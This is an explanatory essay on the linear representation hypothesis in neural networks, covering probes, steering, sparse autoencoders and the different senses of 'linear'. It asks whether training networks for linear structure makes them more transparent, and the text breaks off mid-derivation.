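# Linear representations and interpretability: does making a network's activations more linear make it easier to understand, and what happens when a measure of interpretability is optimised?

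## Activations, directions and linear probes

Neural-network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between its input and its output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not choose the values of its millions or billions of weights, and inspecting those values one at a time explains very little. Researchers therefore look for larger units to describe, and for several years a popular candidate has been the direction. The linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that a concept, meaning a property of the input or output that a person can name, such as "toxic" or "French", corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of the numbers the network computes internally. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted 11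 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the work they reviewed uses the hypothesis to justify a method without testing the hypothesis itself.

If networks are readable where the linear representation hypothesis holds, researchers might want to train them so that it holds in more places. This may or may not help people understand the networks better, and stating that question precisely requires some vocabulary.

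### Activations and the residual stream

An activation, or hidden representation, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model computes one such vector per layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If a layer outputs d numbers, each token's vector is a point in d-dimensional space. In current language models, d is in the thousands.

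Most of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into an initial vector, its embedding, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector is the residual stream. Each layer "reads" from the stream, which means that it multiplies the current vector by matrices of learned weights, and "writes" to it, which means that it adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. A standard layer does this twice, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

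h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from the residual streams of other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block applies the same nonlinear function separately at each token position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate attention with the word "bank". Its embedding carries no context and might represent a financial institution, but attention can add information from the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish", so that the vector represents a riverbank.

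Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of all the block outputs so far. This is a simplification because, although the addition is linear, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters a block, and that the attention and MLP blocks compute nonlinear functions.

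A direction is a fixed vector v in activation space. The dot product v·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, is a single number for each activation h. When v has length 1, that number is the projection of h onto v, or how far h extends along v. A single neuron corresponds to a v with one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. Those axes have no special status in the residual stream, so a concept's direction may run at any angle to them. The idea that directions carry meaning goes back at least to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one direction encodes gender across many words.

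### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To look for a concept's direction, researchers usually fit a linear probe, a linear function that predicts the concept from activations:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and b is a single number that shifts every score equally. The researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the activations at one layer, and searches for the w and b that minimise the prediction error. The network's weights don't change. The usual error is the squared difference between prediction and truth for a numerical target, and the logistic loss for a yes-or-no target. The logistic loss converts each score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Many researchers add a penalty on the size of w. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of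 w, to probe language models for quantities such as the latitude and longitude of places. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that they set the strength of the penalty by how well the probe decoded data not used in the fitting.

Suppose that activations have two entries and that a trained probe for "French" has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence with activation (1.5, 1) has a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The logistic function turns this into a probability of about 0.82, so the probe classifies the sentence as French. A sentence with activation (0.5, 2) has a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 and a probability of about 0.18, so the probe classifies it as not French. The line where the score is zero divides the plane into two halves, one for each class. In more dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface.

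R² is one of two common scores for probes and is used when the target is numerical. It is the share of the target's variance that the fit explains, calculated as one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the target from its mean. If three cities lie at latitudes 40, 50 and 60 and the probe predicts 42, 50 and 58, the squared errors sum to 8, the squared deviations sum to 200, and R² is 0.96. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe can score below 0 on new data.

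AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a probe's performance on yes-or-no targets. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If two French sentences score 1.5 and 0.2 and three non-French sentences score −1.5, −0.3 and 0.4, the probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, changing b doesn't affect it, since every score moves by the same amount, but may change many verdicts.

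A concept is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it from the activations. Researchers often then call the concept "represented". Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this inference is too permissive, because a linear probe can also succeed on a rich enough random network.

### What making a representation linear does

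Exclusive-or (XOR) is the standard example of a concept that is fully present in a representation but that a linear probe cannot detect. The XOR of two variables x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| x1 | x2 | XOR | x1x2 | x1 + x2 − 2·x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on the activation (x1, x2) computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. Fitting the first three rows exactly requires b = 0, w1 = 1 and w2 = 1, which gives 2 on the fourth row instead of 0. The probe can't get just the sign right on every row either. That would require b < 0 for the first row, and w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0 for the second and third. Adding the last two inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and since b is negative, w1 + w2 + b must also be positive, but the correct sign on the fourth row is negative.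 If the four cases are equally common, the best linear fit is the constant 0.5, with an R² of 0, and every choice of weights gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

If the activation has a third entry, the product x1x2, then XOR is a linear function of the three entries. It equals x1 + x2 − 2·x1x2 in every row, so the weights are (1, 1, −2) and b = 0. R² and AUROC both rise to 1. A network can easily produce the extra entry. For inputs of 0 and 1, a single unit that computes x1 + x2 − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs exactly x1x2.

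Adding the product x1x2 to the representation adds no information, because it can be computed from x1 and x2. Without the product, getting XOR from the activations takes a nonlinear calculation. Once the network has computed it, a weighted sum is enough. Making a representation linear means having the network do such nonlinear calculations in advance, and storing the results takes up space in the representation. A hundred binary variables have 4,950 pairwise products, in addition to the products of three or more variables.

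### Superposition, sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

In superposition, a network stores more features (properties that it encodes) than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, three directions can fit in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, but a feature of strength 1 along the first then registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models.

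A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in use, which keeps most entries at zero for any one activation. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is most active and guess what it stands for. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites an evaluation in which these entries did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

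Steering means adding a vector to activations at run time to change behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its usual maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. In the worked example, adding 0.4·w = (0.8, −0.4) to the second sentence's activation raises its score from −1.5 to 0.5. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, and an experiment is needed to test whether the network's output also turns French.

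Ablation means removing a direction or a component from the activations to see what depends on it. To remove the direction w, we subtract (w·h/‖w‖²)·w from each activation h. The first sentence's activation, (1.5, 1), becomes (0.7, 1.4), whose dot product with w is zero, so the probe's score is just b. If the network still handles French as before, that is evidence against the direction being important, although Barez and colleagues warn that redundant copies of the information elsewhere can produce the same result.

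Steering and ablation test whether a network uses an encoded concept, which a probe alone can't establish. They change or remove the concept and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lee and colleagues formally separate claims about the step from input to activation, which probes can help test, from claims about the step from activation to output, which require evidence from intervention.

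### From readable activations to transparent networks

The argument for training networks to be more linear has two premises. The first is that linear activations are easier to read, and the second is that a network that is easier to read is better understood. The argument concludes that developers should train for linearity, for instance by adding a term to the training loss that rewards it. The XOR table makes the first premise somewhat plausible, but "linear" has several senses and the table illustrates only one. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which draws a conclusion about what people know from a property of vectors.

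An interpretability proxy is a measurable quantity, such as probe accuracy or sparsity, used as a stand-in for how well people can understand a network. ("Proxy models", as Barez and colleagues use the term, are instead simpler networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that imitate the original.) Transparency is the degree to which people can correctly explain and predict what a network does from its internals. A computer can calculate a proxy from activations and labels, so it can be included in a training loss. Measuring transparency is slower because someone has to study the internals, commit to an explanation or prediction, and compare it with what the network then does.

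A variable can become linearly decodable without making the network easier to understand, and a network can be easy to understand even when a linear probe fails. XOR illustrates both cases. Suppose a network has activation (x1, x2) and outputs x1. If the product x1x2 is added as a third entry with no connection to anything downstream, the R² of a linear probe for XOR rises from 0 to 1, but the network's outputs stay the same and still do not depend on XOR. An observer who took the perfect score to mean that the network decides by XOR would understand it less well than someone who had never fitted a probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* makes the general point that a variable can be decodable even if the network does not use the probe's direction. Conversely, someone who knows that the original two entries are x1 and x2, and that the network outputs the first, can predict its output without error,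 even though every linear probe for XOR on those two entries performs at chance.

A proxy may still be a fair guide in networks that nobody has trained to score well on it, where probe accuracy and human understanding could easily rise together. Once the proxy is part of the loss, training favours any change to the weights that raises the proxy score. One such change is the idle third entry, which gives a perfect probe score without reducing the network's performance on its task.

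## What "more linear" can mean

Researchers use "linear" for at least six properties of a network. Some concern a single concept, some the whole activation, one the map from input to output, and one the path that activations take through a sentence. A network can have one of these properties without the others, so a developer who wants "more linear" activations has to choose which property to train for. The number of features that have the property also matters. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. One counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but the weak one is nearly impossible to refute because its defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the "some".

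The days of the week make a useful test case for all six properties. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and places the days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round. If Monday is day 0, day k has the activation

h_k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

This is an idealised version of a structure found in real models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of the days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

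### Decodable concepts

The weakest property is linear decodability, which requires only that a linear probe can predict the concept. Lee and colleagues turn it into a claim that an experiment can refute. The researcher fixes the model, the layer, the set of inputs, the concept y, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

average error of W·h + b as a prediction of y ≤ ε

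A network has more of this property if the error falls, or if more concepts meet the tolerance at more layers. The choice of concept can decide the result. Lee and colleagues recount that probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99 per cent. (The stricter notion of a "linear world model" adds conditions meant to exclude trivial successes.)

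Every day of the week on the circle is decodable. If we project all seven activations onto Wednesday's vector, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Wednesday from the other days without error, giving an AUROC of 1. But the best linear fit to a target that equals 1 on Wednesday and 0 on other days has an R² of only 1/3, because the other six days' scores are far from equal. The same property is therefore perfectly linear by one common measure, AUROC, and mostly nonlinear by another, R².

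### One direction per concept

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a much more demanding definition in 2024. They worked with the last step of a language model, in which the probability of the next token y after a text x is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector, which the network learns and uses to score the token y. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) restates the framework, defining a binary concept W as a variable that switches the output from one word, Y(0), to another, Y(1), such as from "king" to "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, because "king" and "queen" both have French counterparts.

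A concept has a direction γ̄_W among the unembedding vectors if all its word pairs differ by a positive multiple of the same vector:

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α·γ̄_W, with α > 0

A concept can also have a direction λ̄_W among the activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines this direction by two conditions. Adding any positive multiple of λ̄_W to an activation must raise the probability of the concept and leave the probability of every causally separable concept unchanged.

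Because the word pairs share a direction, the concept can be decoded from the activation. The formula for P(y | x) gives log(P(queen)/P(king)) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α·λ·γ̄_W, so the projection of the activation onto γ̄_W is proportional to the log-odds that the model assigns to "queen" over "king". The projection reflects the model's prediction, which may be wrong about the person in the text.

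Steering requires λ̄_W, and the two directions generally differ. Xiong points out that we can replace every γ(y) by A(γ(y) − γ₀) and every λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀, without changing a single prediction. (A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.) The matrices cancel in the dot product, and γ₀ shifts all the scores equally. Ordinary angles between unembedding vectors therefore have no fixed meaning. Park and colleagues instead define a causal inner product as one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Their concrete choice is

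⟨γ, γ′⟩_C = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. With this choice, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W is the direction to add to activations.

For example, suppose unembedding vectors have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1, the gender direction is (2, 1), and the language direction is (2, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 3, but their causal inner product is 2·2/4 + 1·(−1)/1 = 0. Adding (2, 1) to an activation raises the gender score by 5 and the language score by 3, so it also makes words in the other language more likely. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1) raises the gender score by 2 and doesn't change the language score.

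A network is more linear in this sense if the differences between word pairs are closer to parallel and if steering has fewer side effects. Orthogonality alone is weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal, and rescaling by the covariance can produce near-orthogonality even between concepts that are not causally separable. The definition covers little of what interests interpretability researchers. Nguyen and Leng object that no pair of single tokens captures truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. The theory applies only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear separation and the most effective steering in the middle layers.

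The weekdays do not meet this definition. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Friday's activation gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday. "Next day" is a rotation by 51.4 degrees, which a single matrix can perform for all seven days but adding a single vector cannot. Doubling Wednesday's vector also doesn't mean "more Wednesday", since a day is not a matter of degree. In real models, a vector's length may still carry some information. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied in how strongly they favoured one of two days. Activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre when the sentence was evenly split than when it was fully committed to one day.

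### Activations as sums

A third property concerns the whole activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

where each c_i is the vector of one concept present in the input. Sparse autoencoders use a version with strengths, in which each dictionary vector has its own coefficient. More of this property means that the sum leaves a smaller error, for a dictionary of a given size and a given number of active entries. Without those limits the property is empty, because a dictionary with a separate vector for every input rebuilds every activation perfectly.

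The weekday circle satisfies the equation in this trivial way. If the dictionary has seven vectors, one per day, each activation is a sum with one term. The seven vectors are not linearly independent, since any two of them span the plane. They also add up to zero, so Wednesday's vector is minus the sum of the other six.

Zhang and McCoy raise a different objection, that plain sums ignore order. A network can't reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7 using only the sum of vectors for "2", "1" and "7", because 2, 7, 1 has the same sum. Giving every pair of number and position its own unrelated vector solves this, but 20 numbers in 6 positions then need 120 vectors. These vectors also don't capture what "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" have in common.

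Their alternative is the tensor product representation. It gives each content (the "filler") a vector f and each position (the "role") a vector r, and binds them by taking the outer product f rᵀ, a matrix with every product of an entry of f and an entry of r. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

f₂r₁ᵀ + f₁r₂ᵀ + f₇r₃ᵀ

If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u₂ whose dot product with r₂ is 1 and with the other roles is 0. Multiplying the sum by u₂ leaves only f₁, the vector for the number in second place. This operation is linear, so a linear probe can succeed on such a representation. Analogies also hold, because changing the second number from 1 to 5 leaves the other terms unchanged and adds (f₅ − f₁)r₂ᵀ, whatever the other numbers are.

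Zhang and McCoy fitted these structures to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences. When they replaced the network's own encoding with the fitted one, the network gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time on average. For simple sentences in large language models, the fits explained over 60 per cent of the variance. These results are decent evidence that activations are sums of bound pairs in the cases they tested, but Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles by hand.

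### Storing features and reading them back

A sum tells us how features enter an activation. It doesn't guarantee that a later layer, or a probe, can get them out again. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two requirements. Let z be the list of strengths of m features, of which at most k are nonzero for any input. Linear representation means that the activation is

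f(z) = Az

where column a_i of the matrix A is the vector that feature i contributes. This is the sum again in matrix form. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i with

|b_i·f(z) − z_i| < ε

for every allowed z. Since b_i·Az is the sum of z_j(b_i·a_j) over all features j, the probe vector must have a dot product close to 1 with its own feature's vector and close to 0 with the others.

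A feature's two vectors needn't be the same. For example, a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8) are far from orthogonal, but the probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) still recovers "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy. Garg and colleagues construct extreme cases in which a feature's two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If all the vectors must have length close to 1, however, the two nearly coincide. Sparse autoencoders also learn two vectors for each entry, one for detecting it and another for writing it back. Researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's true direction, but on this account each has its own role.

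Requiring linear readout raises the number of dimensions d that a network needs. With nonlinear decoding, a classical result from compressed sensing shows that

d = O(k log(m/k))

dimensions are enough, where O means "at most a constant multiple of". The decoder searches among all the lists z that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. For linear decoding at a fixed ε, Garg and colleagues prove that

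d = O(k² log m)

dimensions are enough and that

d = Ω((k²/log k)·log(m/k))

are necessary, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is possible. The difference lies in k. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the requirement for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

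The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice uses random vectors. In enough dimensions, every pair of them has a dot product below ε/k, so the total interference from k active features stays below ε. By this bound, a million features with 10 active at once and ε = 0.5 fit into about 23,000 dimensions. With 20 active at once, the same construction uses about 91,000. The proof of the lower bound starts from the matrix of all dot products b_i·a_j, which has rank at most d. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. A counting argument then gives one probe that 2k features disturb this much. At least k of them push it in the same direction, so their combined error exceeds ε. Adding a bias and a standard activation function to the probe barely changes the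 bound.

In the weekday example, two dimensions are enough to store all seven days but not to read them linearly. Adding the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday gives about 1.25 times Wednesday's vector. Any linear probe that accepts Wednesday and rejects an activation of zero must also accept this sum, because it has the same direction as Wednesday's vector and is longer. A nonlinear decoder can use the length to tell the two apart. Linear access can also exist without linear storage. In the earlier XOR example, a probe can read x1 and x2 exactly from the activation (x1, x2, x1x2), but the third entry isn't a weighted sum of x1 and x2.

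Training a network of fixed width for linear readability may therefore force it to hold fewer features or to activate fewer at once. The bounds cover every possible combination of k features, so a real network could need less width if many combinations never occur. Requiring only linear storage, and not linear readability, doesn't impose this limit on features.

### Linear for one input at a time

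"Linear" can also describe the network's computation. A linear map multiplies every input by the same matrix, and a language model doesn't do that. But many of its nonlinear steps multiply the input by a factor that itself depends on the input. If we compute the factor once and then hold it constant, what remains is linear:

output = J(x*)·x*

where x* is the particular input and J(x*) is a matrix that the network's own calculations determine.

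*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* uses the activation function SiLU, x·sigmoid(x), as an illustration. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it at that value gives the exact output, 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Multiplying 2 by the ordinary derivative of SiLU at that point, 1.09, would give 2.18. Freezing factors like the sigmoid throughout the network produces a matrix that the paper calls the "detached Jacobian" (a Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives). The method requires linear layers without bias terms.

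Tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 reproduced the original output almost exactly. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* later became *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports errors about a millionth the size of the variation in the output. Since existing models already have this property nearly exactly, there is little reason to train for it. A stronger version would have the same matrix serve many inputs, but the detached Jacobian has to be recomputed for each one. (Linearity between successive layers is different again, because there one matrix has to approximate the step from a layer to the next for all inputs.)

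A network that doubles the day number on the weekday circle shows how little local linearity implies about concepts. It must map (x, y) to (x² − y², 2xy), which doubles the angle and so takes Tuesday, day 1, to Wednesday, day 2. This map is nonlinear, but for any one day it equals the matrix with rows (x, −y) and (y, x) multiplied by (x, y). This matrix rotates by the day's own angle, so it differs for each day. Applying Tuesday's matrix to Wednesday gives Thursday, but the correct answer is Friday.

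### Straighter paths from word to word

The last property concerns the order in which activations occur. As a language model processes a sentence, the activations at one layer form a path, with one point per token. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, measured how sharply it turns. If x_k is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

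c_k = arccos( v_{k+1}·v_k / (‖v_{k+1}‖ ‖v_k‖) )

A straight path has a curvature of 0, so lower average curvature means a straighter path. The idea comes from research on vision. If a representation moves in a straight line, a system can predict the next point by continuing the last step.

Hosseini and Fedorenko averaged curvature over 8,408 sentences. In GPT2-XL, curvature fell substantially from the early layers to the middle ones, and for many sentences it rose again towards the output. An untrained copy showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone does not explain the fall. Larger models straightened the paths more. Straightening also increased as the training data grew from 1 million to 10 million to 100 million words, but a billion words did not increase it further. They also gave a model the first three tokens of human sentences and let it write seven more. Its continuations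 followed straighter paths than the human ones.

The authors suggest that straightening may be why the better models predict better. Their evidence is correlational, and a path doesn't have to be straight to be predictable. If a text lists the weekdays in order, the path on our circle turns 51.4 degrees at each day. Repeating the step from Monday to Tuesday leads to (0.25, 1.56), well away from Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), whereas a rotation predicts every day exactly.

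### Which representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims and that its members differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Suppose that we replace every activation h by Ah + t, for an invertible matrix A and a fixed vector t, and adjust the next layer to undo the change. We could regard this as the same representation in different coordinates. Whether a statement about "the representation" is still true afterwards depends on the statement, and Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the largest set of changes that they survive:

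| Changes that count as mere redescription | What survives them |
|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible A, and any shift | Constant displacements between activations, decodability by a probe with a bias, the dimension of a subspace |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, and any shift | Also angles and cosines between directions, and leading principal components |
| Isometry: rotation or reflection, and any shift | Also lengths, distances, the size of an intervention, and the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder |

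If we stretch the weekday circle to three times its width, it becomes an ellipse. Adjusted probes can still pick out every day, and a single matrix still maps each day to the next, but the days are no longer at equal angles. The weekdays therefore stay decodable under affine changes, but they are only guaranteed to stay in a circle under the narrower set of similarity transformations.

Probe vectors and steering vectors behave differently under such changes. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe vector w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same score. For example, if both are (2, −1) and A doubles the first entry of every activation, the steering vector becomes (4, −1) and the probe vector becomes (1, −1). Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. But comparing their directions by cosine makes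 sense only after choosing a notion of angle, and adding a probe vector to activations also requires a fixed scale.

Yao and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify four things: the changes G that count as redescription, the kind of object M that represents the concept, the procedure F that extracts it, and the property P that they assert of it. Changing coordinates before or after the extraction must give the same object, and the property must hold in all the allowed coordinates:

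F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m), for every g in G

Here φ is the representation and m is the extracted object. A study can slip from one set of assumptions to another midway. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues on why models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues add a vector at its original length to activations, where length matters, and also remove the vector's direction from activations, where length doesn't matter. Both interventions work, but they support different claims.

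The architecture also limits the choice of G. An attention block scores pairs of tokens by the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every score unchanged but changes the angles between keys. In ordinary attention, the function that the network computes therefore doesn't determine those angles. One objection is that a developer has one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the network in use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the geometry must be stable across training runs before anyone can draw a general conclusion from it. For someone who monitors a single deployed model, the objection seems sound to me, because a probe has to work with that model's actual geometry. The reply matters more for training, because a change of coordinates alone might improve a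 loss term that rewards certain angles or lengths.

 

Training may be unable to add some linear properties to a model without changing its predictions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem about models that all give the same probability to any given output. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all such models or in none of them.

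### Implications and tools

Few of the six properties imply one another, and different tools depend on different ones. Circuit analysis, for example, traces how particular components of a network combine to produce an output. It follows information that one component writes and a later one reads, so it usually depends on both linear storage and linear access.

| Property | What it implies | What it does not imply | Tools that rely on it |
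|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is linearly decodable | None of the other properties | That the concept has one direction, or that the network uses it | Linear probes |
| A concept has one direction (Park and colleagues) | The model's log-odds for the concept are linearly decodable at the last layer | That whole activations are sums of such directions | Steering, ablation of a direction |
| Activations are sums of concept vectors (linear storage) | Swapping one concept for another shifts the activation by a constant vector | Linear access, unless the vectors are independent or nearly orthogonal | Sparse autoencoder dictionaries, steering, circuit analysis |
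| All features are linearly accessible | Each feature is linearly decodable | Linear storage | Linear probes, the detecting half of a sparse autoencoder, circuit analysis |
| The map is linear for a fixed input | One output splits exactly into contributions from the input tokens | That any concept has a direction, or that two inputs share a matrix | Circuit analysis of a single prompt |
| Paths from word to word are straighter | Continuing the last step predicts the next activation better, if steps keep their length | That any concept is decodable | None of these tools |

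## The argument that linear structure makes a network easier to interpret

Linear activations might be easier to read for several readers: the network's own later layers, a researcher with a probe, and a researcher who edits activations. With a premise for each reader, the argument for training networks to be more linear is:

1. A network's own parts read activations through linear maps, so a linearly encoded concept is one that they can use.
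2. A linear probe is a weak reader, so when it succeeds the credit belongs to the representation and not to the probe.
3. If concepts add up in an activation, researchers can read, remove and change them one at a time.
4. Therefore a network with more linear structure is more transparent.

At best, the premises make this conclusion likely, because none of them mentions what people can explain and predict.

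### Premise 1: a network's parts read through linear maps

The components of a transformer nearly always read activations by first multiplying them by a matrix. Attention blocks, MLP blocks and the unembedding that scores each token all do this. If a concept has its own direction, one row of such a matrix can pick it out.

The premise is therefore true as far as "can use" goes, but it doesn't follow that the network does use every linearly encoded concept, or that it uses only those. The idle third entry in the XOR example is perfectly decodable and has no effect. And an MLP block can use a concept that has no direction. If relu(z) stands for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, then

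XOR = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

so a block with two hidden units gets XOR from the plain activation (x1, x2) in a single step. Something similar may happen with facts in real models. Lee and colleagues cite work on language models that had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies. A linear map from the subject's activation to the object's captured the capitals well but not the chief executives.

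### Why training produces linear structure

If networks can work without linear structure, how often it appears needs explaining. Researchers have looked for the cause in the architecture, the training objective, the data and the course of training.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* starts from the architecture. Its main theorem is about a feature f that occurs in several contexts and that a linear reader W can recover in all of them. This means that some fixed weights φ satisfy

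φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where g assigns a number to each value of the feature. Let w = Wᵀφ. Two contexts with the same value of f then have the same dot product with w, so they can differ only at right angles to it. What the reader picks up about f lies along w in every context. This adds little to the definition, which already requires a linear reader to recover the feature. The theorem doesn't tell us which concepts a network must make recoverable.

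The accompanying experiment is more informative. It used a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic arrange the numbers in a circle. With the MLP output, the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems without forming the circle, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. With some other random seeds, the circle did form and the probe succeeded. The linear output layer therefore seems to be part of the reason for linear structure, at least in the layer just before it. In any transformer, many of the components that take input from earlier layers are MLPs.

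The paper also predicts that a word's own activation gives the direction for its concept, so the activation for "France" should pick out "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head used such directions to match 83 per cent of descriptions to the correct country out of five. In GPT-2 Small, the best head sorted sentences into six emotions with 17 per cent accuracy, which is chance, while the model's own output probabilities gave 50 per cent on the same task. Both models have the same linear interfaces, so something else must explain the difference in their results.

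*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes linear representations to the training objective and gradient descent. It models language with hidden yes-or-no concepts. Each combination of values has its own token, and each context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". As in the framework of Park and colleagues, the language model predicts the next token from the dot product of a context vector, here f(x), and a token vector, here g(y).

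Suppose first that gender is independent of all the other concepts and that 60 per cent of cases are male. In any context that leaves gender open, a well-trained model must satisfy

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

and the same equation must hold for "man" and "woman". The two difference vectors have equal dot products with every such context, so they are the same except in components that these contexts never register. But real concepts are seldom independent. A sentence about a nurse can leave gender open and still shift the odds. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the difference vectors lie in a subspace of small dimension.

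Their other mechanism needs no independence, because it relies on contexts that settle the concept. If the text has already made clear that the ruler is a man, "queen" should have a probability of zero. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Let Δ be the difference vector of a word pair, male minus female, and let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of a context that settles on male and one that settles on female. The loss for the pair is

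exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

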